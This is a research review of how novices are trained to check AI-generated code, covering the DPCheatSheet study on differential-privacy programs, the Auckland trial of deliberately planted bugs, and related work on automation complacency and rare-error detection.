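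Mason, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Something's different*, trained people to find errors in a virtual Lego model of a cargo bag before an airdrop. Participants saw ten errors, such as a twisted cable, and four harmless differences, such as a battery box in another colour. Everyone heard which were errors. Half also heard why, for instance that twisted cables can make the bag spin in flight, while the colour of the box only shows who made it.

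Participants who had heard the reasons were better at accepting harmless differences in the test. In a second experiment, this advantage carried over to another bag for which nobody had heard reasons. Code reviewers need the same skill, because a correct private program can look quite unlike the textbook version, and the programmers who judged generated assertions often rejected correct ones. But the participants had studied a correct bag beforehand and could compare each photograph with it from memory. The test for the first bag also reused the ten errors they had already seen, so it could not show whether they would notice a new one.

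## Does example-based training help novices find errors in private analysis code?

Chu and colleagues gave students two flawed privacy programs and asked them to find the mistakes. Students who had just studied a set of worked and erroneous examples found 67% of them, compared with 15% for students who had studied the subject in a more ordinary way. The training, called DPCheatSheet like the paper, teaches people to check and repair differential privacy code written by a language model. Wang and colleagues credit it with pioneering what they call semi-automated differential privacy, in which a model helps non-experts design and build private programs.

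The gap between the groups is too large to be explained by chance. It is less clear what the students learned, because the test contained only the five types of mistake covered in the training.

### From a checklist to DPCheatSheet

The training grew out of the prototype whose checklist of questions about possible faults was too hard for the novices who tried it. Users ticked the faults they saw, described them and asked for a repair, then repeated these steps until they saw no more faults.

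A screenshot in the paper shows how hard this was. The program shown adds noise to the number of errors in each product, using `sensitivity = 1` and ε = 1 each time, and prints an average of 107.74. One question is whether the sensitivity fails to reflect the largest change that one privacy unit can make. It does, because a user can log any number of errors. Another question is whether the program exceeds its total budget, which it also does. Anyone who can work out these answers has little need for the questions.

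Checklists can also fail to help experienced professionals. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review code with two security vulnerabilities. Most had at least three years of professional experience. Reviewers told to focus on security were eight times as likely to find the vulnerabilities as those who weren't. Adding a security checklist to this instruction made no significant difference, even when the researchers had cut the checklist down to fit the code and its two vulnerabilities.

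Chu and colleagues decided that novices needed teaching more than a better interface. They went through twelve common analyses, from averages and proportions to t-tests and regressions, and found that making each one private with a model's help required a similar series of decisions, which they set out as seven questions. The table gives the answers for the restaurant that wants to publish its share of long visits.

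| Question | Answer for the restaurant |
|---|---|
| 1. What protection should the program provide? | One customer with all their visits, at a total ε of 1 |
| 2. Does it perform the desired analysis? | Yes, it divides visits over 60 minutes by all visits |
| 3. Where does it add noise? | To both counts, before dividing |
| 4. What is the sensitivity of each count? | 5, because it keeps at most five visits per customer |
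| 5. How does it allocate the budget? | Half to each count, because both include the same customers |
| 6. Does the result make sense? | Noise can make a count negative or the share larger than 1, so the program should trim both counts |
| 7. Is the result too noisy? | No with 10,000 visits, yes with 100 |

The order matters because the sensitivity depends on the privacy unit, and the amount of noise depends on the sensitivity and the budget. The training covers whether a setting comes from the raw data as part of sensitivity, although none of the questions is explicitly about this.

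The second version was a video in which an expert works through the restaurant problem with ChatGPT and explains each check aloud. When the code includes the line `sensitivity = visits_per_visitor.max()`, the expert objects that this number comes from private data. The expert considers using some of the privacy budget on it, but settles on a fixed limit of five because the data cover one week and few people visit the same restaurant more often than that. The expert then tells ChatGPT what is wrong and how to fix it.

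ChatGPT calls this an "excellent point" and adds the clipping, but the program it returns still isn't private at ε = 1. It uses the full budget on each of the two counts, so the total ε is 2. Someone who stopped checking after the first successful repair would miss this error, but the expert's sequence has a separate question about the budget.

The pilot users could follow the expert's reasoning, but they accepted the decisions without considering alternatives. The researchers therefore added five programs written by GPT-4o, each with one mistake of a different type. Learners choose the mistake from three options and immediately see the correct solution and an explanation. At the end they review all five. Every program computes the same share of long visits to the restaurant as before, so learners don't have to understand a new analysis. The pilot users took about ten minutes to complete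 this part.

The same four people tried all three versions. Differences between people therefore can't explain why the last one seemed to work best, but practice could, since by then they had already used the checklist and watched the video.

### The experiment

For the main experiment, Chu and colleagues recruited 24 students, mostly in computing and data science, and split them into two groups of 12. All had programmed for at least a year. Seventeen did not know what differential privacy meant, six had come across it in a class or in research papers, and one had done research on it.

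One group worked through DPCheatSheet. The other watched an online tutorial on Laplace noise, read a handout and answered five midterm questions from a university course on differential privacy. Both groups got an explanation after every question and had no time limit.

The students then had up to 15 minutes, without help from a language model, for each of two programs that ChatGPT had written. These were the program for the average number of events per user and the z-score program, both discussed earlier. Together they contain each of the five types of mistake once, according to the researchers' answer key.

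| Mistake | Program | Trained students who found it (of 12) | Times GPT-4o made it in 15 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial privatization | Average | 11 | 3 |
| Misused sensitivity | Average | 10 | 5 |
| Unprivatized data-dependent settings | Z-score | 10 | 3 |
| Excess noise | Z-score | 6 | 2 |
| Exceeded budget | Average | 3 | 8 |

In total, the trained group spotted mistakes 40 times out of a possible 60, compared with nine times for the comparison group. Four students in the comparison group noticed the data-dependent settings, the group's best result for any mistake, and none noticed the excess noise.

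The trained students also had higher precision, meaning that a larger share of the issues they raised were real mistakes. The reported regression result implies an average precision of roughly 83% for the trained group and 17% for the comparison group. In scoring one answer, the researchers gave the student credit for pointing out that the count of users needed noise and that one user could log many events, but they counted the student's proposal to limit the average to between 0 and 1 as a false positive.

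The trained students found four times as many mistakes as the comparison group but were not much more confident. They rated their own performance at 3.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.0 for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The overall figure of 67% gives each mistake equal weight, but GPT-4o made some mistakes more often than others. Its most common mistake was exceeding the budget, which only a quarter of the trained students found. If each mistake were weighted by how often GPT-4o made it, the trained students' average detection rate would be 59%.

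A program also fails if a single privacy mistake remains. At most three of the 12 trained students found every mistake in the average program, so at least nine would have approved it with its privacy budget exceeded. If those nine had fixed everything else they could find, the program would have had a privacy loss of 14 instead of 1. There is no good evidence that the training helped students find the mistake they missed, because in groups this small even a result of three students to none could easily be luck.

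### Separate products, shared users

The averaging program publishes a figure for each of seven products at ε = 1. Several trained students said afterwards that they had seen nothing wrong with the budget because they thought these releases could share one budget, as in parallel composition, since the product categories do not overlap.

Each event belongs to a single product, but the same user can have events for several products. The task was to protect users, so the seven privacy losses add up. If the task had been to protect single events, the students would have been right about the budget, and so would the program's `sensitivity = 1`.

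In *Differential privacy in practice (easy version)*, Desfontaines (2018) recommends asking how much one individual can influence everything a program publishes. Suppose the program counts users who are under 35, have an iOS device, are colour-blind, or joined in the past month, with a separate count for each group. One person can be in all four groups, so each count needs four times as much noise as it would if the groups didn't overlap. The code can look the same in both cases, a loop that adds noise to one count after another, so the programmer has to know from another source how many groups one person can be in.

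Sometimes both rules apply to the same program. Chu and colleagues give an example in the prompt they used to ask GPT-4o to check its own code. A restaurant publishes the numbers of long and short visits on each of five days, and nobody comes more than once a day. Each visitor is in only one of a day's two counts, so together those counts use the budget once. But the same person may come on all five days, so the privacy losses from each day add up. If each of the ten counts has a privacy loss of ε, the total is 5ε, not ε or 10ε.

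The practice programs in DPCheatSheet probably did little to prepare students for this. Each program published one share, whose numerator and denominator plainly include the same customers. A student could learn to split the budget between those two counts without considering whether separate categories contain the same people.

Splitting the budget seven ways is always safe, but it adds a lot of noise. *Plume* (Amin, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2022) describes a less noisy fix that Google uses in its system for private statistics. The program limits how many groups each person can appear in. If that limit is L and each group's release has a privacy loss of ε, the total privacy loss is at most Lε, however many groups there are. To enforce the limit, the program picks L of each person's groups at random and discards that person's records in the rest.

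A repaired average program needs two noisy counts per product. If each user were limited to two products, one person would affect at most four counts instead of 14, so each count could have a quarter of the budget. For a product that still had 5,000 users and an average of four events, the typical error would fall from 0.025 to about 0.007. However, people who use many products would lose most of their data and count for less in the averages. With a limit of one product per user, the students' assumption would be true, and each product could have the whole budget.

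### Other explanations for the gap

The trained group spent an average of 24.3 minutes on its materials, almost twice the comparison group's 12.4. If the comparison group had stayed for another 12 minutes and learned as much as in the first 12, its score would have doubled to 30%, still less than half the trained group's score. Extra time may have helped, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the trained group did better.

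Excess noise was scored as an error, although it is not a privacy mistake. Chu and colleagues write that they asked students for the errors that prevented the programs from satisfying differential privacy, but in the task wording they print, students are asked for "all the errors", which would include excess noise. Leaving that mistake out makes little difference to the result, as the trained group still found 34 out of 48 (71%) and the comparison group nine out of 48 (19%).

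The researchers do not report assigning students to the groups at random. Their statistical analysis adjusts for prior knowledge, but measures it with only four questions, which are based on those of Ngong and colleagues and do not cover sensitivity. Still, most of the 24 students did not know what differential privacy means, so it seems unlikely that one group started with such a large advantage. The researchers also do not report whether the people who marked the answers knew which group each came from. Trained students had learned the researchers' way of describing the mistakes, which may have made their answers easier to mark as correct.

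A more serious possibility is that the trained students did well because they knew which mistakes to expect. With two programs and five types of mistake, there were ten possible answers, five of them correct according to the answer key. The trained students gave about four answers each. Someone who picked four of the ten at random would be right twice on average, finding 40% of the mistakes with a precision of 50%. The trained students did clearly better on both measures, so they must have understood the code to some extent. But 40% is far above the 15% of mistakes that the comparison group found. Knowing the list could therefore account for almost half the gap between the groups, although the students had to explain each mistake briefly, which makes guessing harder.

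In *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, Slavin and Madden (2009) call tests of this kind "treatment-inherent", meaning that they cover content only the trained group has studied. In their example, pupils who took Latin lessons would score far higher on a Latin test than pupils who had not, but the test would not show whether the lessons improved anybody's English vocabulary.

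Slavin and Madden compared the two kinds of test in studies that a US government clearinghouse had accepted as sound evidence. On treatment-inherent tests, the average effects were 0.45 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.51 in reading. On tests of content that both groups had studied, the averages were −0.03 and 0.06. In one study of reading software, children who used the software scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than children who had not been taught the skill, but 0.46 lower on the same test than children who had learned it from a teacher.

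A newer meta-analysis of 45 effects from 30 studies, *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, found that effects were 0.24 standard deviations larger on tests the researchers made themselves than on independent ones.

The gap in the privacy experiment is far bigger, at more than two standard deviations, judging by how much of the variation in students' scores the training explains. One would expect an effect of this size when a test covers the specific material taught. It is convincing evidence that the students learned to find the five mistakes, but weak evidence that they had become better at verifying private programs in general.

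The five mistakes are worth learning to spot because they covered everything the researchers found wrong with GPT-4o's 15 programs. The students also had to recognize them in two analyses that the training had not used. Chu and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and acknowledge that newer models may make other mistakes, so they propose to keep updating the examples. They also say that the list is incomplete. It comes from programs that add noise to numbers and publish the results once under pure differential privacy, without a privacy library. An analyst who repeatedly queries the same data, for example, also has to track the total privacy budget used.

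The test can't show whether trained students would notice a sixth type of mistake. The z-score program contains one, because its results table includes the exact error rates, but the answer key omits this leak. A student who pointed it out may have received a lower precision score.

The students also knew that both programs were wrong. Because this was true of both groups, it can't explain the gap between them, but it probably raised both scores. Braz and colleagues found that just telling reviewers what kind of problem to look for had a large effect. In an experiment they describe, none of the students whose instructions left out security stored passwords securely, while 12 of those explicitly told to do so achieved at least some security. In ordinary work, someone whose program runs and prints a sensible average has no such warning, so the trained students' detection rate there would probably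 be lower than 67%.

No student saw a correct program in the test, so nobody knows how often trained students would reject one. Every program in the practice quiz also had exactly one mistake. In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers rejected about a quarter of the correct assertions they saw. Rejecting correct programs will matter more as models improve and write more of them, particularly if the user then asks the model to fix a program that has no mistake.

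It is also unclear which part of the training worked. Students praised the video for showing them which parts of the code to check and the quiz for revealing what they had misunderstood. No group had only one of the two, so the experiment can't show whether erroneous examples add anything to a worked one.

Chu and colleagues name the choice of comparison materials as a limitation, since people can teach themselves in many ways. They had also tried handouts alone, free web searches and other reference materials, and found these less effective, so the comparison they chose was not an especially weak one. But the comparison group learned concepts, while the trained group learned what mistakes look like in code. A third group could have received a single page with the five mistakes and their corrections, which the researchers had already written as the prompt for GPT-4o's self-check. If students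 who read that page did nearly as well as the trained group, most people could skip the video and the quiz.

### The students' own analyses

Five of the trained students came back at least three days later to write a private program. Each chose a question to answer using data about students' social media use, sleep, mental health and relationships. Each program had to protect individuals at a total ε of 1. The students could use ChatGPT and the training materials, and they had no time limit.

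| Student | Analysis | Minutes | Exchanges with ChatGPT | Mistakes fixed | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Z-test | 23 | 6 | Partial privatization | Exceeded budget |
| P2 | Linear regression | 44 | 19 | Misused sensitivity, excess noise, exceeded budget | None |
| P3 | Linear regression | 45 | 14 | Partial privatization, exceeded budget | None |
| P4 | Multiple regression | 26 | 8 | None | Misused sensitivity |
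| P5 | Linear regression | 46 | 6 | Excess noise, exceeded budget | Exceeded budget |

On average, the students fixed 63.3% of the mistakes in their programs. This average weights students equally, so P4, who missed the only mistake in their program, lowers it a lot. Together, the students fixed eight of the 11 mistakes. Two of the five programs were valid at the end.

None of the six untrained novices in the first study had produced a valid program, but comparing them with the five in the follow-up is weak evidence about the training. The follow-up had no untrained group. Its instructions supplied the privacy unit and the budget, which the earlier novices had to choose. The data were also easier to work with, because each student presumably filled in the survey once, so nobody had to limit how many records a person contributed. The five had volunteered to return, so they may have been the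 more interested or more confident members of the trained group.

The study does show that trained students could apply what they had learned to analyses the training never mentioned. P1, comparing TikTok users with Instagram users, noticed that the program added noise to the number of "yes" answers but not to the total. P3 asked ChatGPT whether the sensitivity estimate could be tighter, and got a more accurate result. The students also fixed three of the five budget mistakes, a better rate than in the test. This time they had the materials in front of them, and overlap is easier to recognize between two statistics about the same survey respondents than among figures for seven products.

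Of the five students, P2 and P4 asked ChatGPT about the possible mistakes covered in the training, P1 and P5 looked for mistakes in the code themselves, and P3 did both. P2 produced a valid program and P4 did not, so asking about known mistakes is not reliable by itself. The two students with valid programs had the most exchanges with ChatGPT, and P1 and P4 stopped after about half the time the others took. Five people are too few to show whether persistence led to the valid programs.

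P5 fixed one mistake but introduced another. The program fitted a regression line to test whether students who use social media more sleep less. It computed a few sums over all students and added noise to them, which is a sensible design, but the slope and intercept changed a lot from run to run. After some trial and error, P5 instead added the noise directly to each student's hours of use and hours of sleep. The results became more stable, but the new version did not split the budget between the two columns, so it exceeded the budget again.

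The new results may also have been wrong, because noise in the predictor pulls a regression slope towards zero. Suppose daily social media use has a standard deviation of 1.5 hours and the program limits it to a range of eight hours. At ε = 1, the noise on each value has scale 8, and the estimated slope shrinks to about 2% of its true size. Repeated runs would agree fairly well, since nearly all would find almost no relationship between social media use and sleep.

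## What do students do when AI-generated code is broken on purpose?

In the privacy training, students practised on flawed programs before they worked with an assistant. A teacher can also plant errors in the assistant's answers, so that students practise checking while they use it. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this with 917 students in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland. Students who edited a program with a planted bug usually got it working. But they could tell from failing tests that the program was wrong, and a privacy novice lacks that help.

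### How the bugs get into the code

Students described a program in words on a website, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote it in C. The site ran each program against hidden tests before the student saw it. If the program failed, the student received it unchanged. I will call these cases prompt failures. They often meant that the student had described the task wrongly or left something out.

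If the program passed the tests, the site sent it back to the same model with instructions to add a realistic bug. The model wrote five versions, and the student received the first one that compiled but failed the tests. About 7% of the time, none of the five qualified and the student received the correct program.

In one task, students needed a function that sorts part of a list. One student mistakenly asked for a function that reverses that part, and received a program that did so and failed the tests. When the student asked for sorting instead, the model wrote a correct program, but the site changed one line of it:

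```c
for (int j = i + 1; j <= end; j++)    // what the model wrote
for (int j = start; j <= end; j++)    // what the student saw
```

The original loop compares each number only with those after it, while the altered loop also goes back over the earlier ones and puts them out of order. Other planted bugs count every negative number twice, return a position that is one too high, or start a binary addition with a carry of 1.

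The five tasks formed a take-home lab in 2025, and students had to solve two of them for credit. The researchers warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read the code carefully and edit it where needed. The site did not reveal which bugs were planted. It tried to break every correct program, so students could rarely finish a task by prompting alone.

### Editing the code or revising the prompt

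The researchers analysed 2,636 sessions, each covering one student's work on one task. The sessions contained 6,071 repair turns, in which a student responded to a faulty program. About half of these turns followed prompt failures and half followed planted bugs. The table covers sessions in which the first program was faulty.

| | After a prompt failure | After a planted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code | 45% | 68% |
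| Student revised the prompt | 52% | 31% |
| Success after editing | 63% | 92% |
| Success after revising the prompt | 43% | 88% |
| Success overall | 51% | 90% |

An edit counted as successful if the student got the program working before sending another prompt, even if that took several attempts. A revised prompt counted as successful if the model's next program passed the tests before the site broke it again, so the student still received a broken program. The 88% success rate for revised prompts is less impressive than it looks, because the student's earlier prompt had already produced a correct program and the next one was likely to as well.

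Planted bugs were also easier to repair by design, since each was added to a working program. The median repair changed four characters, compared with 24 after a prompt failure. Pădurean and colleagues therefore do not attribute the difference in success to where the bug came from.

The difference in what students chose to do was statistically reliable only in the two easiest tasks, counting negative numbers and finding the last zero. In the sorting task and a task with a grid of numbers, it could have been due to chance. Binary addition produced too few planted bugs to tell. The tasks also contributed unequally to the overall percentages. By my calculation from the reported shares, sorting and binary addition accounted for 37% of the prompt failures in the table but 8% of the planted bugs.

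Over all repair turns, students edited the code after 49% of planted bugs and 35% of prompt failures. These rates are probably lower because students who preferred prompting contributed more of the later turns. A successful edit ended the task, while a new prompt usually produced another faulty program.

The prompts also differed in content. The researchers classified 204 of them by hand. After an initial prompt failure, 31% of the classified prompts corrected the function's signature (its name, inputs and result type), and 28% extended the task description. After planted bugs, students most often guided the model on the repair, which they did in 33% of the classified prompts across all turns.

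Whether a student should rewrite the prompt or edit the code depends on the error. If a program reverses a list because the student asked for that, the student needs to change the prompt. If the program is one character away from correct, editing it is quicker than describing the change. Private analysis requires both skills. A novice who asks only for "differential privacy" has to specify the privacy unit and the budget, and may still have to find an incorrect `sensitivity = 1` in the code after doing so.

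### No comparison group

The study had no group that used the same site without planted bugs, and no later test of whether students had become better at checking code, so it can't show that the planted bugs taught them anything. It also can't show that students would edit code when they don't have to, because the lab made editing almost unavoidable. The site's logs would not show whether a student had pasted a broken program into another chatbot.

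A comparison with the previous year's course cannot show whether planted bugs led students to edit more code. The 2024 site had no planted bugs, but it also did not let students edit code, so any increase in editing the following year could have come from the new editor, the warning or the planted bugs. Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, studied more than 900 students who used the 2024 site. Among 174 students whose repair strategies the researchers classified, the most common strategy was clarifying the prompt. Fewer students reported tracing the code or studying the failed tests, and the researchers suggest planting bugs as one possible remedy.

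Even without planted bugs, some students seem to have judged code before running it. *Prompt Programming* (Pădurean, Denny and colleagues, 2025), another analysis of the 2024 course, found that students ran 65–70% of the generated programs and were much more likely to run a correct one than an incorrect one. They may have read the code closely or just noticed something obvious, such as a wrong function name. Either way, a fair test would have to show that planted bugs add to the checking students already do.

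Pădurean and colleagues propose experiments in which some students get planted bugs and others don't, followed by new problems or a delayed test. They also suggest that students could be required to submit a hypothesis about the bug, or a test that exposes it, before requesting new code on the site. Two earlier tools teach these skills separately.

### Explaining a bug and exposing it

In HypoCompass, the learner acts as a teaching assistant, and a language model plays several beginners who come for help with faulty programs. The learner writes tests to investigate each program, then chooses one of several possible explanations for the fault. If the explanation is right, the simulated beginner fixes only the fault it describes. If it is wrong, the beginner expresses confusion and points to behaviour that the explanation doesn't fit.

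Ma, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?*, tested practice on deliberately broken AI-generated code with 19 novices in hour-long sessions. The novices scored 11.7% higher on a test after the practice than on one before it, and finished 13.6% faster. Scores improved more on explaining bugs (15.8%) than on choosing good test cases (6.1%). People wrote the bugs in both tests, and these differed from the bugs in the practice, so the novices had not simply memorized answers. However, the study had no control group, and people often do better on a second test because they know what to expect.

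In BugSpotter, learners write a test that makes a faulty program fail. They read a description of what the program should do, then supply an input, the wrong output the program will give and the correct output. One program is meant to add up the positive numbers in a list but adds up the negative ones instead. For the list 1, −2, 3, it returns −2 when it should return 4.

In *BugSpotter*, Pădurean, Denny and Singla (2024) gave three such exercises to 741 students in the Auckland course. When a language model wrote the exercises, the success rates were 67%, 41% and 39%. Students did slightly better on exercises written by an instructor, but the difference was not significant. The study measured how hard the exercises were, not whether students learned from them.

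These rates are well below the 92% for students who edited code with planted bugs. The tasks and scoring differed, so the gap is only suggestive, but finding an input that reveals a bug is plausibly harder than repairing a program after a test has supplied one. In one exercise, a program for average rainfall crashed when there were no valid measurements. An ordinary list such as 1, 2, 3 would not reveal that fault, so the student had to think of trying an empty record.

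A novice checking a private analysis has to do this kind of thinking without a failed test to prompt it. To expose a wrong `sensitivity = 1`, the novice has to come up with two neighbouring datasets whose totals differ by more than 1. In a BugSpotter exercise for privacy, students could supply such a pair, and software could then calculate both totals without noise and check whether they differ by more than the stated sensitivity. None of these studies included such an exercise.

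The Auckland method would be harder to adapt because it relies on tests to establish that the original program is right and the altered one is wrong, and ordinary tests can't establish either for privacy. An expert would first have to approve a correct program. The teacher could then easily plant an error, such as changing a 5 to a 1, and would already know the answer.

### Misleading learners and losing their trust

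Learners who miss a planted error may end up believing something false. The users of the faulty statistics chatbot rarely reported its errors and did much worse on their practice problems. Stevens News reports that people with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests that instructors might introduce such chatbots only after students have learned the basics.

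An experiment in mathematics had a more encouraging result. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners 12 problems and randomly assigned them to get either no feedback or feedback from a language model that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got none, although they were more confused and took longer. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

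The group whose feedback was wrong half the time had no significant advantage over the group without feedback. Constant errors may be easier to guard against, though the experiment doesn't establish a difference between the two groups. In Auckland, about 93% of the programs students responded to were faulty, so students could safely assume that something was wrong and had little practice deciding whether a program was good enough to keep.

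Pădurean and colleagues respond to the worry about trust by saying that they do not aim to undermine students' confidence in AI or in themselves. They want code review to become an ordinary part of using an assistant, so they kept the bugs small and provided feedback. This is a good answer to the worry about false beliefs, at least for C, because a student is unlikely to mistake a planted bug for correct code when the program keeps failing its tests. In a privacy exercise, the teacher would have to reveal and explain the error afterwards, as in the privacy training.

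The students' comments were mostly favourable. About 52% agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and about 64% said they understood their own code better than AI-generated code. In the written answers, they most often mentioned practice in understanding code and debugging. One compared the exercise to training with chess puzzles, and another had decided to use only AI code that they understood. But the written question was about the exercise's benefits, so students had little reason to mention harms.

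One student's answer shows how the exercise could distort trust in language models. After reading in the questionnaire that the model had made mistakes deliberately, the student wrote "I had my suspicions" and suggested that language models in general give wrong answers to keep people prompting. The bugs aren't evidence of that, because the researchers planted them. The study did not measure trust before and after the exercise, so it can't show whether many students drew similar conclusions.

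Planting errors in students' own work can also lead them to think their original code was flawed. In *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities*, Frazier and Damevski (2026) had a model add security flaws to students' finished projects. They randomly assigned 71 students to see either their own altered code or a textbook example. Some students said they had discovered that their code was less secure than they thought, although the model had added the flaw. Of twelve survey questions, only the one about confusion showed a significant difference, in favour of the altered projects, and one such result in twelve could easily be chance. The study did not test whether students could find flaws.

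Such misunderstandings are more likely when errors are inserted secretly. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built chatbots on a site that secretly replaced some answers with false ones. The site did this when a separate model rated a learner's instructions low for clarity, precision or coherence, and stopped when the ratings improved. A learner could reasonably conclude that well-written instructions prevent false answers, which is at best partly true.

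The Auckland researchers list disclosure as a question for future work. HypoCompass largely avoids the problem because learners know from the start that the simulated beginners need help with faulty code. Ma and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to protect learners' confidence, since the mistakes are somebody else's. Novices rated their confidence in debugging 15% higher after the session than before it.

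## What does training in checking leave unsolved?

Students in the privacy experiment were asked to find mistakes, but at work people have to decide for themselves whether to check a program at all. A person who can find errors may not be in the habit of looking for them, and a test made up of flawed programs measures only the ability to find them.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Awareness of AI mistakes was high, and many respondents reported checking, for example by comparing an answer with other online sources. Such comparisons work for a date or a dosage but are less useful for a program that nobody else has written.

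### Students who knew and did not check

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria during a semester-long team project in a course that encouraged them to use AI. In focus groups afterwards, a moderator asked what they did when the AI gave them information they didn't know how to validate. One student said, "I would try to keep going." Another said, "Cross your fingers," and four more nodded.

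These students did not think the AI was always right, and one called it an "intelligent gaslighter". But they had tight deadlines, and many could not judge its code. Almost all had rated themselves as confident programmers at the start, but the project required web development, and 20 of the 43 had no experience of it. One said that nobody on their team felt they knew more than the AI, so they saw no reason not to trust it. Another, when asked about checking, said they had given the same problem to a second AI model and got similar answers.

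Much of this came from a lack of ability as well as from habit. A student who had used the same tools in a work placement reviewed all the code the AI wrote and could debug it. One team accepted whatever the AI produced until the project "failed spectacularly". The whole team then spent three hours watching tutorials on their web framework and concluded that the AI could not handle the framework without more guidance. Others said that a lighter workload gave them time to look things up themselves. One student learned to control the AI better but still relied on it heavily because there was so much code to write in so little time.

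Cassee and colleagues interpreted conversations and deliberately did not count how many students had stopped judging the code, so the study can't show how common this was. Answers to their rating-scale questions gave little sign of it, with almost everyone reporting that AI saved time or helped the team reach its goals. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people to describe their own checking.

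Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, found a similar pattern in 621 diary entries by 207 students who were building apps in teams at Karlstad University in Sweden. Some students didn't check code that seemed to work before adding it, and the errors surfaced only when the app ran. Ahmad doesn't report how often this happened, and the diary entry quoted alongside the claim describes a long, useless answer from ChatGPT rather than a hidden bug. The paper is more useful for its explanation, which is that students turn to AI for things they don't know, but would need to know those things to check its answers. Telling them to verify is therefore not enough, because verification is "a competence, not merely a behavior".

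In both courses, the software eventually revealed at least some of the errors, but a private analysis never reveals that its `sensitivity = 1` is wrong. If the team in Victoria had been publishing private statistics, it would have seen no spectacular failure and would have kept its good opinion of the AI. Novices writing this kind of code therefore need someone else to show them the failure.

### Practising with an aid that fails

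Psychologists who study automation have tried this. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid against the system's readings.

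These participants had practised finding faults by hand in a four-hour session, so they had the skills to check the aid, unlike many of the students in Victoria. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it also missed two of ten faults during training. In the 100-minute test after training, the aid missed two faults and finally gave one wrong diagnosis.

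| | Only warned | Warned and saw the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute with no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not catch the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Did not catch the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone had little effect. Experiencing a failure made a large difference, and the warned group caught up once it had experienced one too. But the lesson was narrow, because when the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 74% of participants carried out the wrong repair, in about equal proportions in the two groups. They had typically looked up only 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. About a fifth of those who followed the wrong advice had looked up every reading that proved it wrong.

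Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from their group, in which the aid gave trainees wrong diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. These trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard a warning, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

Generated code can fail in both ways. A false comment that one user can change a count by at most 1 is like a wrong diagnosis, because the reader can check it. A program that never clips is more like a missed alarm, because no line shows the problem. If the finding carries over, practice with wrong lines may not make people more alert to missing ones, and practice with five types of mistake may not make them suspicious of a sixth. The comparison is loose, though. The experiment had 23 usable participants and a single wrong diagnosis. Participants could also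 use the readings to check whether the aid was right, while a person checking a private program has to work out the sensitivity for themselves.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that the tendency to follow an aid into error affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The drop from 80% to 18% suggests that training can still reduce particular lapses. The review also finds that people neglect to monitor automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A data scientist with a deadline usually has more competing tasks than the spacecraft operators, who had two.

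### When errors are rare

Nearly every program in the privacy training and the Auckland lab was faulty. As models improve, a reviewer may see many correct programs for every flawed one, and people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of people searching images. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* describes the 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that drew attention to the problem. People searching displays a little like airport baggage scans missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff found a similar rise, from 10% to 31%, when they made targets rarer. But when they let people take back their previous answer, misses of the rarest targets fell to 10%. They concluded that people had often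 seen the target but had already pressed the key for "absent", and they doubted that radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, would have the same problem.

Evidence from radiology suggests that even specialists miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how well specialists read the same mammograms when cancer was rare and when it was common. They missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, but 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common, according to the summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The finding matters for code review because that is also slow, skilled work.

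When targets are rare, people seem to become more reluctant to report them but no worse at recognizing them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rarer, people needed much more evidence before they said "present", a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not change detectably. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average may be too high. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in the title of their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

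The shift was also larger when people were told after each answer whether they were right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was usually nothing to find. Privacy reviewers rarely get such feedback, so the effect on them could be weaker. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start to count borderline cases as the rare thing.

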